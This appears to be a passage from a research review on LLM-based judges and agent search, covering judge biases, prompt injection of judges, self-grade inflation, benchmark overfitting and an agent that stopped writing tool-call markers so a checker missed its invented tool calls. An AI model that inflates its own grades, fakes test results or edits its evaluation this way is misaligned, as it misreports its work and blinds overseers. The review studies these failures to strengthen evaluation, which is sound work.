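By 2025, researchers had documented that LLM judges prefer longer answers, the answer shown first and their own writing. Newer models still have these preferences. For *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who wrote them. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. Both ranks are for the same answer, so a model doesn't appear biased just because it writes well.

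All eight judges favoured their own answers, placing them 1.22 positions higher on average than the other judges did. The preference appeared with and without a rubric. Revealing the authors' names weakened it by only 0.09 positions, so hiding the names does not remove it.

Rubrics with more verifiable items seem to reduce self-preference bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found comparatively little bias on items about following instructions. Self-preference is also not universal. In *UXBench*, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro strongly favoured their own families, but Claude Opus 4.7 ranked Claude models too low.

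Candidates in an agent search often all use the same model, so a judge's bias toward that model's output raises all their scores and may leave the ranking unchanged. This bias matters more if candidates can choose which model to call, because switching to the judge's own model could raise a candidate's score without improving its work.

A search can change length more easily, since one line in a prompt can do it. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Ten of the twelve chose longer responses more often than the annotators did, though these judges were mostly older than those in the medical study. The comparison with people matters because longer responses may really be better. Asking for an explanation didn't consistently improve a judge's agreement with the annotators. Judges often gave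 reasons that fitted their verdicts even when the annotators disagreed with those verdicts, so a coherent explanation is weak evidence of a sound grade.

Before a search, designers can measure such biases by changing an output's style while keeping its content. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests for confidence bias by wording wrong answers assertively and right answers hesitantly. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers twelve biases and uses only cases the judge originally got right, to separate bias from ordinary mistakes. If the judge gives numeric scores, the average change in score after a change of style estimates B.

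### Approval without merit

LLM judges sometimes approve outputs that have almost no merit. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, cites a 2025 finding that trivial pieces of text could make strong judges accept wrong answers. Ansari and colleagues cite a later experiment in which long medical answers still scored well after researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

An output can also contain text addressed to the judge, an attack known as prompt injection. It can work because the judge receives its instructions and the output as one stream of text. Clearly marking the output as material to be graded reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Before a search, designers can test the judge on empty, irrelevant and manipulative outputs, and reject it if it gives them passing grades.

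Such a test covers only tricks that the designers know about. Zhou's experiments show how optimisation can find subtler errors. A small Qwen model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and learned from those verdicts. The share of its answers that it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou had suppressed the model's reasoning to keep accuracy low. When the model could reason, it got most problems right, and the gap between approval and accuracy was much smaller.

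The gap between the judge's pass rate p and the true accuracy a follows from the judge's two error rates:

$$p - a = (1 - a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,\text{FNR}$$

FPR is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FNR is the share of right answers that it rejects. If nearly all answers are right, the judge has few wrong ones to accept. The risk of accepting wrong answers is therefore greatest on hard tasks, where designers may most want a search to find improvements.

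Another of Zhou's experiments is closer to an agent search because it involves selection without training. A model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, and a judge chose among them without being able to run them. With a single program per problem, the judge approved about 47%, and 27% passed hidden tests. When it could choose from 16, it approved about 88% of its choices, but only 29% passed.

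A panel of judges offered limited protection. Three judges from different model families, all of which had to approve an answer, accepted 44% of the mathematics model's wrong answers before it learned from its own verdicts and 55% afterward. Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's worked much better. On a smaller sample, the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers with this method, compared with 72% when it was told to recompute the answer. However, the judge has to be able to solve the problem, and the smallest judge in the programming experiment did worse with this method. The method also requires a single answer to compare, which an essay doesn't have.

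Some of a judge's errors are easier to exploit than others. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". One artificial grader accepted 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern to which ones. The model trained against it memorised these errors one by one, so after training the grader accepted over 80% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, but only about 35% on new questions, as chance would predict.

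Errors with a pattern did spread to new questions. When a grader rewarded long answers, its student gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. Another judge wrongly rejected eleven of twelve correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Its student then refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this type that it had previously got right. A majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss because the judges made the same error.

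These experiments changed the weights of small models. The distinction probably also applies to agent search, which changes prompts and code, because a prompt can easily contain a general rule such as "write at length".

### Models that grade themselves

The risk is greatest when a model grades its own work. Africa and Ting, whose self-grading experiment was discussed earlier, explain why with a short mathematical argument. If a model can always give itself the top grade of 1, and honest work earns at most r < 1, then doing so earns it at least 1 − r more than honest work would each time.

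To test this, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: classifying film reviews, doing single-digit arithmetic and summarising news. In one condition, the model graded itself and the grade was its reward. In a second, it graded itself but the reward came from an external measure. A third had no self-grading. The first two conditions differ only in whether the model's grade determines its reward, so comparing them isolates the effect of the incentive.

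On summaries, the average self-grade exceeded measured accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade counted and by about 0.55 when it didn't. The difference of 0.37 is the better estimate of what the incentive added. Accuracy was measured with ROUGE, which scores word overlap with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words scores poorly and an honest grade for it looks inflated. On film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the excess was only about 0.20 when the grade counted. Models that inflated their grades didn't always abandon the task. Mistral did so while keeping an arithmetic accuracy of 0.75.

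The experiment covered two small models and a very simple way to manipulate the reward. Africa and Ting note that larger models might resist manipulating it or do so more subtly. They also warn that a model aware of how people use its self-assessments might inflate them even when they don't affect its reward. The problem is more immediate in an outer loop, where it can arise without any training. If a candidate's own grade counts towards its score, an edit that tells the candidate to grade generously will win. The remedy is again to use a grade that the candidate can't control.

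### What a judge can notice

Despite these faults, judges can catch problems that a fixed formula misses. The lookup table that passed 97% of the visible tests for a C compiler contained no compiler. A judge reading the source code could well have noticed this, even if the designers hadn't anticipated that shortcut.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a field report on searches over prompts, Wahi (2026) criticizes LLM judges harshly but calls them the only scalable option for evaluating meaning. Wahi's system still uses one to review proposed edits, including for signs of overfitting, and other systems use models to look for tampering. In Wahi's system, a failed mechanical check overrides the judge's approval, so an edit that fails the checks can't get through by fooling the judge.

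Mechanical checks cover little of what matters in essays and plans, so the realistic alternative to LLM judges is human graders. Humans cost far more and have their own biases. Zhou cites research in which people, like models, preferred convincing answers to correct ones. A search without any judges would have to leave out many valuable tasks or rely on a crude measure such as word overlap.

### Searching for a better judge

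A judge is a model with a prompt, so a search can try to improve it if there is something to score it against. In an early prototype of Wahi's, the judge rated codebases from 1 to 5, and an optimiser rewrote its instructions to bring the ratings closer to reference scores. One edit replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing ratings, and the evaluation harness silently recorded a 3 for every codebase. Since 3 was close to the average reference score, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the program kept the edit. Counting a missing rating as a failure would have prevented this.

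*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more careful version, in which agents and their evaluators evolve together. "Red Queen" refers to a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. Each archive entry contains agents that do the task, evaluators, and a "meta-agent" that edits them all.

The search runs in epochs. During each epoch, one frozen evaluator grades all the task agents' work while the program tests rival evaluators on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with trusted labels, such as papers with known acceptance decisions. A rival replaces the current evaluator at the end of the epoch only if it has a higher score on a cautious estimate of accuracy. For an evaluator with s correct and f incorrect verdicts, the basic estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution. A rival with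 9 correct verdicts out of 10 gets about 64%, so it would not replace a current evaluator with 80 out of 100, which gets about 73%. This makes it harder for a rival to win by luck on a few examples.

After an evaluator is replaced, the program deletes all scores that depended on the old one and regrades old candidates when the search returns to them. Otherwise it would compare grades from different judges.

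The main baseline, HGM-H, combines HyperAgents' editable agents with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search method and keeps its evaluator fixed. The table shows the best agent from each search. DeepSWE is a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks.

| Domain | Anchor for the evaluator | Measure | HGM-H | Red Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Patches labelled by test results | Held-out tasks solved | 75.0% | 82.1% |
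| Polyglot | Accepted and rejected pull requests | Held-out tasks solved | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Research papers | Acceptance decisions on papers | Acceptance by four automated reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Olympiad proofs | Human grades | Mean grade out of 7 from three automated graders | 3.73 | 4.33 |

In a fifth domain, designing rewards for a simulated four-legged robot, the system changed the training tasks instead of the evaluator. The average score on a held-out jumping task rose from 0.306 to 0.365.

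The coding gains are small in absolute terms. On DeepSWE, the two agents solved 23 and 21 of the 28 held-out tasks, and on Polyglot the difference was three tasks out of 166. Better reviewing also seems unlikely to have caused the DeepSWE gain. The search found its best coding agent before the last reviewer took over, and all the earlier reviewers accepted at least 80% of the patches that failed the tests. Iacob and colleagues write that those reviewers gave the search almost no signal. The last reviewer accepted only 21% of failing patches, but also only 35% of passing ones. Most of the accepted edits changed code that the coder and the reviewer shared, and those edits may have helped the coder more than the reviews did.

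The winning agent's lead in proof-writing depends on which graders are counted. One of the three graders had evolved alongside that agent. Without that grader's scores, the agent's average falls to 4.03, which is above HGM-H's 3.60 but slightly below the 4.08 of a hand-built system. The hand-built system also earned full marks more often, 55.0% of the time compared with 48.3%.

For research papers, the gain is larger and appears with all four reviewers, but the reviewers differ widely in strictness. One accepted 5% of the best writer's papers and another accepted 86%, so an acceptance rate of 40.5% is a poor measure of how good the papers are. No human expert graded any of the generated papers or proofs.

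The paper domain also has the clearest example of a search satisfying a fixed judge. In a separate run with one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, Iacob and colleagues never replaced the reviewer. By the end, it accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, although it judged only 78% of the anchor papers correctly. In the run where they did replace the reviewer, the final one was right on about 95% of the anchor papers it had assessed, though that estimate is imprecise. It still accepted about 90% of the writer's papers.

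### When the anchor is weak or missing

If every evaluator's estimated accuracy on the anchor is within η of its true accuracy there, the promotion rule ensures that a replacement is at most 2η less accurate on the anchor than its predecessor. This guarantee doesn't extend to work unlike the anchor's examples. The anchor for papers consisted of ordinary research papers, and HGM-H's reviewer accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as it accepted those.

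Iacob and colleagues addressed this by collecting the AI-written papers that each displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarding its successors for rejecting them. The new objective was

$$Q_P = \tfrac{1}{2}p_+ + \tfrac{1}{4}p_- + \tfrac{1}{4}r_P$$

where p<sub>+</sub> and p<sub>−</sub> are the reviewer's accuracy on accepted and rejected anchor papers, and r<sub>P</sub> is the share of the collected AI papers that it rejects. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human-written papers and 29–31% of AI-written ones. Its accuracy on human-written papers was 80%, compared with 88% for HGM-H's reviewer.

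Iacob and colleagues describe this as correcting a bias, and it may be, but nobody established how good the AI papers were. If they were worse than the human ones, accepting both at the same rate is still too generous. If some were good, r<sub>P</sub> rewarded the reviewer for rejecting good work. Human grades for even some of the collected papers would help settle this.

Many anchors are also less independent than they look. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 codebases in Wahi's benchmark, and a language model tuned to match their scores labelled the other 39. Wahi acknowledges that this returns a language model to the role the report argues against, but says the alternative was to have no benchmark.

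Some tasks have no anchor. A ten-year business plan, for example, may take ten years to prove right or wrong. A new judge for such a task can be compared only with other judges, and agreement among them is weak evidence because of the shared blind spots that Zhou and Yue and Vance found. Iacob and colleagues concede that evaluators can drift if the anchor is weak, noisy or biased.

The best substitute is probably to have experts grade a sample of the search's outputs as it runs, including some of the highest-scoring ones. If a judge agrees with the experts 80% of the time, a random sample of 100 outputs estimates that rate with a standard error of 4 percentage points. This is precise enough to detect a collapse in the judge's accuracy, but not to choose between two similar judges. If the experts can't tell good plans from bad ones either, a rising score shows only that the judge is giving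 the plans higher scores.

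## Benchmarks as fitness: overfitting, and what held-out tasks can repair

Even when every answer is graded correctly, a benchmark score can rise because the agent got more attempts or because of overfitting. Researchers can check for the effect of extra attempts by giving a simpler method the same amount of computing, and for overfitting by testing the agent on tasks the search never used. Wang and colleagues criticise earlier work on agent harnesses, including Meta-Harness, for doing neither.

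### Searching compared with trying again

Wang and colleagues used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands in a terminal. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, starting from a minimal agent harness whose only tool was a command line. Each of four methods could run the agent five times per task:

- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts with the unchanged agent harness and picks one.
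- Sequential refinement also keeps the agent harness, but each new attempt starts from a summary of the previous one.
- Harness evolution is an outer loop. It tries five versions of one shared agent harness on all the tasks and revises each version in light of earlier runs.
- Harness scaling revises the agent harness separately for each task.

In one condition, the methods had no tests, so the agent had to judge its own work. In the other, they could use the benchmark's own unit tests as feedback and to pick the final attempt. The table gives the share of tasks solved (pass@1), averaged over the three models and two runs.

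| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, unchanged agent harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% |
| Harness evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 75.5% |

With tests, harness evolution solved 79.0% of the tasks in at least one of its five attempts, while five attempts with the unchanged agent harness solved 82.0%. Retrying, rather than better design, therefore explains the whole 11-point gain over the 67.6% solved in a single attempt.

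Parallel sampling reached 82.0%, however, by picking any attempt that passed the tests that also determined the score. Someone with a new task doesn't have those tests, so the 72.3% is a better guide to what retrying would achieve in use. Retrying also takes five runs for every new task, whereas an evolved agent harness takes one once the search is over. On 10,000 new tasks, retrying would take 50,000 runs and the evolved harness 10,445, including the 445 runs of the search. Even a gain of two or three points could make the search worthwhile, provided it carries over to new tasks.

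To test this, Wang and colleagues used 45 of the tasks to guide the search and 10 to choose the best version, and kept 34 for the final test. The average on those 34 was 63.2% both before and after evolution. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to severe overfitting, but the evidence for that is weak. An agent can only overfit if it first gains on the search split, and when the same 89 tasks were used for both search and test, the gain was just 2.1 points, so the search may have found little. They also suggest that a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the solvable tasks in Terminal-Bench, which would leave few improvements to find.

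Simple methods can also match the later stages of a search over programs. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 such searches by four systems, in a dataset called EvoTrace. They took 15 programs from partway through the mathematical searches, which ran for 100 iterations, and adjusted only the numbers in them, such as step sizes, using 24 evaluator calls per program. For 13 of the programs, this matched or beat the search's final best score. Each program came from the earlier part of a search, so the result doesn't show that tuning could replace the whole search.

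Wang and colleagues got a very different result on long games. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to work out the rules of unfamiliar visual games, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. They compared harness scaling with sequential refinement, giving each a budget of 2,000 actions. Revising the agent harness raised the average over 25 games from 43.3 to 77.5 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 for GPT-5.6 Terra, a gain of about 80% for each model. The agents wrote useful tools, such as one that compares successive frames of a game. On five games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, the average gain was 11%.

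These results are good evidence that editing the agent harness can help more than retrying when a task is hard, unfamiliar and rich in feedback. But each game had its own revisions, and the researchers didn't test whether a harness adapted to one game helps on another.

### Agent harnesses that fit only the search split

Clearer examples of overfitting come from searches for agents that write secure code. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) used SecRepoBench, in which an agent fills in missing C or C++ code in a real project. The project's tests check whether the code works, and a known exploit checks whether it is secure. The paper used 30 tasks for the search and held out another 60. Half of the held-out tasks involved families of crashes that appeared in the search tasks, and half involved families that did not.

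Their own system, Harmony Harness, treats working code and secure code as separate goals. It keeps several agent harnesses at once, each with its own pair of weights λ for the two goals. If f<sub>j</sub>(H) is the score of agent harness H on goal j, and z<sub>j</sub> is the best score so far on that goal, the search tries to minimise

$$g(H) = \max_j \; \lambda_j \,(z_j - f_j(H))$$

Suppose the best scores so far are 75 for working code and 80 for secure code, and each weight is 0.5. A parent with scores of 70 and 60 has weighted shortfalls of 2.5 and 10, so g, the larger of the two, is 10. A child with scores of 75 and 56 has a higher average than its parent, but its g is 12. A rule based on the average would keep the child, but the rule based on g rejects it because it falls further behind on security.

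Harmony Harness also makes the proposer decide whether each edit is general or specific to the benchmark, and stores the two kinds separately. Another operation looks for misplaced parts. For example, it may replace a hardcoded fact with a step that looks the fact up. When the agent runs, a planner chooses which parts to use for each task.

Yu and colleagues compared this system with Meta-Harness and the Darwin Gödel Machine, both of which rewrite the agent harness as a single block. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the code worked and resisted the exploit, averaged over three runs. Each task counts for 3.3 points.

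| | Search split | Held out, familiar crashes | Held out, new crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evolution | 46.7% | 50.0% | 36.7% |
| Meta-Harness | 53.3% | 56.7% | 43.3% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 60.0% | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Harmony Harness | 76.7% | 86.7% | 66.7% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine gained the equivalent of four tasks on the search split and one on familiar crashes, but lost one on new crashes. Its descendants' code helps explain the difference. One descendant treated every bug as a read past the end of a buffer, reached through code that decodes UTF-8 text. Another used a fixed list of repairs for writes past the end of a buffer. Each shortcut worked often enough on the search split for the search to keep it.

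The other rows show less overfitting. Meta-Harness gained about the same on all three splits, and Harmony Harness gained 30 points or more on each. Overfitting is greater for security alone. Harmony Harness gained 36.6 points on the search split but 20.0 on new crashes, and the Darwin Gödel Machine gained 20.0 points on the search split but nothing on new crashes.

In a separate comparison, Yu and colleagues report that an agent harness rewritten as a single block scored 35.0% on the held-out tasks, compared with 43.3% for the unevolved harness, a difference of five tasks out of 60. The single-block searches in their main comparison, including two Meta-Harness runs that optimized for only one goal, averaged between 43% and 50% on the same tasks, no worse than the unevolved harness. The 35.0% score is therefore weak evidence that this kind of search usually makes an agent worse.

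Harmony Harness's large gains also need a caveat, because its agents do more work per task. On BaxBench, a benchmark of secure web applications, the evolved agent used about 63,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task, compared with about 32,000 for the unevolved agent. The researchers didn't test the unevolved agent with twice as many tokens.

One variant of the search scored 100% on working code, on security and on both together. Its proposer could read the grader's raw error output, and its acceptance rule kept any child that passed at least as many functional tests as its parent. Yu and colleagues inspected the winning agent's code and found that it wasn't secure. The scoring files were protected, so the perfect scores came from gaming the grader rather than tampering with those files.

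They blame the acceptance rule for relying on scores from the tasks the proposer was optimising against, and conclude that designers must check results on held-out tasks. But inspection exposed the problem, and they give no held-out score for this agent. If its code blocked only the particular exploits in the search split, testing it on new exploits would have revealed that limitation. But if it could fool the same kind of grader on any task, its held-out score would have been just as misleading.

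### Public tests and fixed workloads

Programming contests offer a natural test for overfitting because the organisers often keep some test cases private. EvoTrace includes searches on ten contest problems from the Japanese site AtCoder, where a program earns a score for how good its solutions are. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 of these searches on the private tests. In nine, the private result got worse even though the public score had improved. It improved in another nine and didn't change in the remaining 12. (Their breakdown by problem lists the same nine failures but 35 results in all.)

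Six of the nine losses were under 70 rating points and may not be meaningful. The other three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 points while OpenEvolve gained 1,606. Like the searches in SpecBench, these systems evolved programs, not agents.

Searches can also produce programs that do well only on the workloads used to score them. *AICHILLES* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for valid inputs on which an evolved program does worse than the human-written original. In 30 evolved programs for jobs such as scheduling database transactions, the tool found 49 distinct weaknesses: 25 in running time, 11 in memory use, 7 in correctness and 6 in solution quality.

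One of the jobs is to decide which graphics processor should run which language model. The original program has 45 lines of code and does this in a single pass. An evolved version has 456 lines, tries many possible arrangements and scores higher on the benchmark. But its running time grows much faster as processors are added, which could delay the system's response to a change in demand. On some workloads, its arrangements are also worse than the original's.

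Not all of these weaknesses are overfitting. If an evaluator ignores memory use, a program may use too much memory even on the search workloads, and new workloads scored the same way won't reveal it. Zhou and colleagues also searched specifically for bad cases. Two scheduling methods will often each beat the other on some inputs, so a single bad case doesn't show that the evolved program is worse overall, though crashes on valid input are harder to excuse.

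The researchers then added their tool to the search and penalised candidates with weaknesses. The final programs avoided those weaknesses, but their benchmark gains shrank, and some scored close to the human-written baseline. At least part of the original gain had therefore depended on designs that do badly elsewhere.

### Gains that carried over

There is also evidence that agent search can find general improvements. An agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine found using Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed the search's initial agent when run with either o3-mini or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In another test, a search guided only by Python tasks produced an agent that was better at other programming languages too, including C++, Rust and Go.

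The tests with other models provide little evidence about overfitting to tasks, since they used a benchmark that had guided the search. The tests with other languages are more persuasive, because a trick that fits a particular set of Python problems is unlikely to help with Rust.

The same system's poor results on SecRepoBench came under different conditions. The original search began with a deliberately plain agent, so there were obvious general improvements to make. It also used more tasks, so hardcoding the details of any one of them helped less. And the hardest SecRepoBench test deliberately used types of crash that had not appeared during the search. Overfitting in agent search seems to depend at least as much on the tasks and the starting agent as on the search method.

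Yu and colleagues also tested agents on a benchmark that had not guided the search. They again scored each agent by the share of tasks on which its code both worked and was secure.

| Search on | Test on | No evolution | Meta-Harness | Harmony Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecRepoBench | BaxBench | 42.9% | 39.3% | 57.1% |
| BaxBench | SecRepoBench | 46.7% | 36.7% | 70.0% |

Meta-Harness did worse than no evolution when transferred between the two benchmarks in either direction, even though its gains had carried over to held-out tasks from SecRepoBench. Those gains must have depended partly on features that all SecRepoBench tasks share. Harmony Harness loaded only its general parts on the other benchmark and kept much of its advantage.

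A test on another benchmark is demanding because the projects, file layouts and instructions all change at once. It can still miss gaming in this case, because both benchmarks grade with functional tests and known exploits.

### Separate splits and a screening judge

The standard protection against overfitting is to set aside two sets of tasks, in addition to those used in the search, before the search begins. Designers use the selection split to choose among the finished candidates and the final split to measure the winner once. The splits must be separate because the highest score on the selection split is partly due to luck.

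The difficulty is that agent benchmarks are small. After dividing up the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, Wang and colleagues had ten for selection, so one lucky success could raise a candidate's score by ten points. The final split has to be larger than people might expect. Suppose two agents get different results on 20% of tasks, and each attempts every task once. The standard error of the difference between their scores on n tasks is then about

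$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2}{n}}$$

With 34 tasks, the standard error is 7.7 points. Reducing it to 2.5 points, half the size of a real 5-point gain, takes 320 tasks. Repeated runs would remove only part of this error.

When data is scarce, researchers in other fields often rotate the splits so that every example is in the final test set once. For an agent search, this means repeating the whole search for each rotation. One Darwin Gödel Machine run cost $22,000, so five rotations would cost $110,000. Rotation also evaluates the search method rather than any single agent, since each run produces a different winner.

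Designers can also try to reject overfitted edits before running them. In Harmony Harness, an LLM judge reads the change from parent to child, along with the proposer's diagnosis of what went wrong, and estimates the risk of overfitting from 0 to 1. The program rejects the child if the risk is above a threshold. Yu and colleagues hide the logs of failed tasks from the judge because, they argue, a judge that sees a real failure can justify almost any edit that fixes it.

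To test such a judge, the researchers need edits they know are overfitted. They plan to copy five real children and plant one edit in each copy. The 11 types of overfitted edit range from code that checks for a task's name to advice that is true only of the search split. Four more types look suspicious but are general, such as a useful tool named after the benchmark. These test whether the judge also rejects good edits.

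For the subtler edits, the researchers don't rely on their own opinion of what counts as overfitting. They compare each child C with its edited copy C⁺ by calculating a generalisation gap:

$$\Delta_{gap} = \big(s_{search}(C^+) - s_{search}(C)\big) - \big(s_{held}(C^+) - s_{held}(C)\big)$$

Here s<sub>search</sub> is the score on the 30 search tasks, and s<sub>held</sub> is the score on the 60 held-out tasks. Suppose the planted edit raises the number of search tasks solved from 15 to 18 and lowers the number of held-out tasks solved from 27 to 26. The search score rises by 10 points and the held-out score falls by 1.7, so the gap is 11.7 points. A general edit should raise both scores by about the same amount, so its gap should be near zero.

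With so few tasks, the gap is a noisy measure. Suppose the edit does nothing, and the agent solves half of the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. With one run per task, the gap would still have a standard deviation of about 9.5 points, so a gap of 11.7 points could easily be chance. Running each task several times would reduce this noise.

Yu and colleagues describe this test in detail but report no detection rates, so we don't yet know how many overfitted edits the judge catches. They present it as a lightweight filter to use before held-out tests, not as a replacement for them. That seems right, because the planted edits cover only the types of overfitting the researchers thought of.

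### Why a held-out set wears out

A held-out split protects against overfitting only while nobody acts on its results. Suppose a team tests an agent on it, dislikes the score, changes the proposer's instructions and searches again. The split has now influenced the search, even though the search program never read its tasks. If the team does this repeatedly, it is running an outer search loop that can overfit to the split.

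Using scores to construct new answers can cause more overfitting than picking the best of many scores. If the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions are decided by coin tosses, nobody can expect to do better than 50% on new ones. Suppose someone fills in 101 answer sheets at random and learns the score of each. The best sheet will score about 62% by luck. But if they reverse every sheet that scored below 50% and then answer each question by majority vote, the combined sheet will score about 79% on these questions and still only 50% on new ones. The vote raises the score on these questions because each sheet's score contains a little information about the answers, and the vote combines that information.

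Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described this kind of attack on the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions in *The Ladder* (2015). An outer loop can do something similar, even if nobody intends to cheat, when it keeps every edit that raises the score and builds the next edit on it.

Their remedy, the Ladder mechanism, limits what the scores give away. It reports a new score only if a candidate clearly beats the best reported so far, and then rounds it. With a step size η, a candidate's actual score s<sub>t</sub> and the previous report R<sub>t−1</sub>, the new report is

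$$R_t = \begin{cases} s_t \text{ rounded to the nearest multiple of } \eta & \text{if } s_t > R_{t-1} + \eta \\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With steps of 5 points and a starting report of 0, six candidates might go as follows.

| Candidate | Actual score | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 40% |
| 2 | 44% | 40% |
| 3 | 47% | 45% |
| 4 | 49% | 45% |
| 5 | 43% | 45% |
| 6 | 52% | 50% |

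Candidate 2 beats candidate 1 by three points, but the search gets no feedback about the difference, so it can't accumulate small lucky gains. It also gets no feedback that candidate 5 did worse than candidate 4. The drawback is that the search also misses real improvements smaller than a step.

The mechanism works because the reported score can rise at most 20 times, however many candidates the search tries. This limits the number of possible sequences of reports, and therefore the number of different candidates that a search could ever produce in response to them. Let N be that number. If the split contains n tasks drawn independently, then with 95% probability the actual score of every one of those candidates lies within ε of its true success rate, where

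$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40N)}{2n}}$$

For 100 candidates fixed in advance, N is 100. For a search that adapts to 100 Ladder reports with steps of 5 points, N is about 10<sup>23</sup>. If the search sees every exact score on 10,000 tasks, N is about 10<sup>396</sup>. The error limit grows much more slowly than N because N appears inside a logarithm. The resulting limits are as follows.

| What the search learns | 200 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
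|---|---|---|
| Nothing until all 100 candidates are fixed | 14 points | 2 points |
| Ladder reports | 38 points | 5 points |
| Every exact score | No useful limit | 21 points |

In the Ladder row, the coarse reports can add as much as 5 more points of error. The mechanism makes a large difference with 10,000 tasks, but with 200 its guarantee is too weak to be useful, and most of the agent benchmarks discussed here have at most a few hundred. These are worst-case limits, and an ordinary search will usually cause much less error, but a team with 200 tasks can't use them to estimate how much.

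The guarantee also assumes that the search receives only the reported number. Agent searches often give the proposer much more, such as full execution logs or the hidden tests of failed tasks. A single log can reveal more about a task than many rounded scores. Designers who want to consult a selection split during the search should therefore withhold its logs from the proposer, even though logs help the proposer most on the search split.

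For small benchmarks, it is safest to use the final split once and then collect new tasks. For coding benchmarks, these can come from bug reports filed after the search has ended. If the reports are also newer than the model's training data, the model can't have memorised their fixes. People still have to write and check sound tests for each new set of tasks.

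## When the candidate alters its own evaluation

New tasks don't protect against this if the candidate's own code helps produce the score. A search over answers can avoid the problem because the candidate program outputs an answer, such as a packing or a proof, that an evaluator the program never touched can score elsewhere. AgentDiscover did this by running candidates separately from the scoring process.

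An agent is hard to separate from its evaluation because its score depends on its behavior during a task. The code that the search edits starts tools, decides when an attempt is finished and often writes the log that the evaluator reads. In some systems, it also keeps notes on earlier versions for the next round of editing. Changing any of these parts can alter the score, or the information used to propose later edits, without making the agent better at its tasks.

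Systems differ in what a candidate can edit. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), agents edit their own code but not the archive or the choice of parents. In HyperAgents, the initial editing agent gets the location of earlier evaluation results and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase. Zhang and colleagues still kept the evaluation criterion fixed there. A fixed criterion can give a wrong score, however, if the candidate writes the records being scored.

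### The markers that a DGM agent removed

This happened in a side experiment in which Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to fix a fault in its own agents. When its input was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. In one log it wrote that six Django tests had passed, although it had run none. Sakana AI adds that such a fake log became part of the model's input, so the model carried on as if its code had passed.

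To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever it really used a tool. A model that imitated the log would copy the markers too, so a checking program looked for them in the model's own text.

Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for a log without imitated tool calls, and only then up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. The agent's score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

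The search ran for 150 cycles. Agent 96 scored 1.67, the second-highest result, with a genuine but partial fix. Its ancestors had improved the record of tool use, and later changes included deleting a claimed tool call from the text when no tool had run. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but the model still invented tool calls. The agent had stopped writing the markers that the checker used to recognise invented calls, so the checker no longer detected them.

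The agent had instructions not to change the markers. Zhang and colleagues had also hidden the checking code from it during self-modification, because they found that such exploits were more frequent when agents could see that code. Neither measure prevented the edit, which looks like ordinary tidying and includes a comment about using a structured format instead of text markers. We can't tell from this whether the model understood the effect on its score, but an outer loop would favour the edit either way.

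This is tampering under the definitions used here, because the edit changed how the agent recorded its results. Rerunning the agent on a clean machine would not have exposed it. The agent's own code wrote the markers, so agent 114 would again have produced a log without them and received a perfect score. A valid check would have to record tool calls outside the agent.

The researchers noticed the problem by tracing the perfect score through the archive to this edit. Sakana AI says this happened in some cases, was easy to detect, and needs more work to prevent. Detection was easy partly because the score was perfect and only two modifications led to it. A similar edit that added only two points somewhere in a long lineage would be much easier to miss.

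### Five roles and seven obligations

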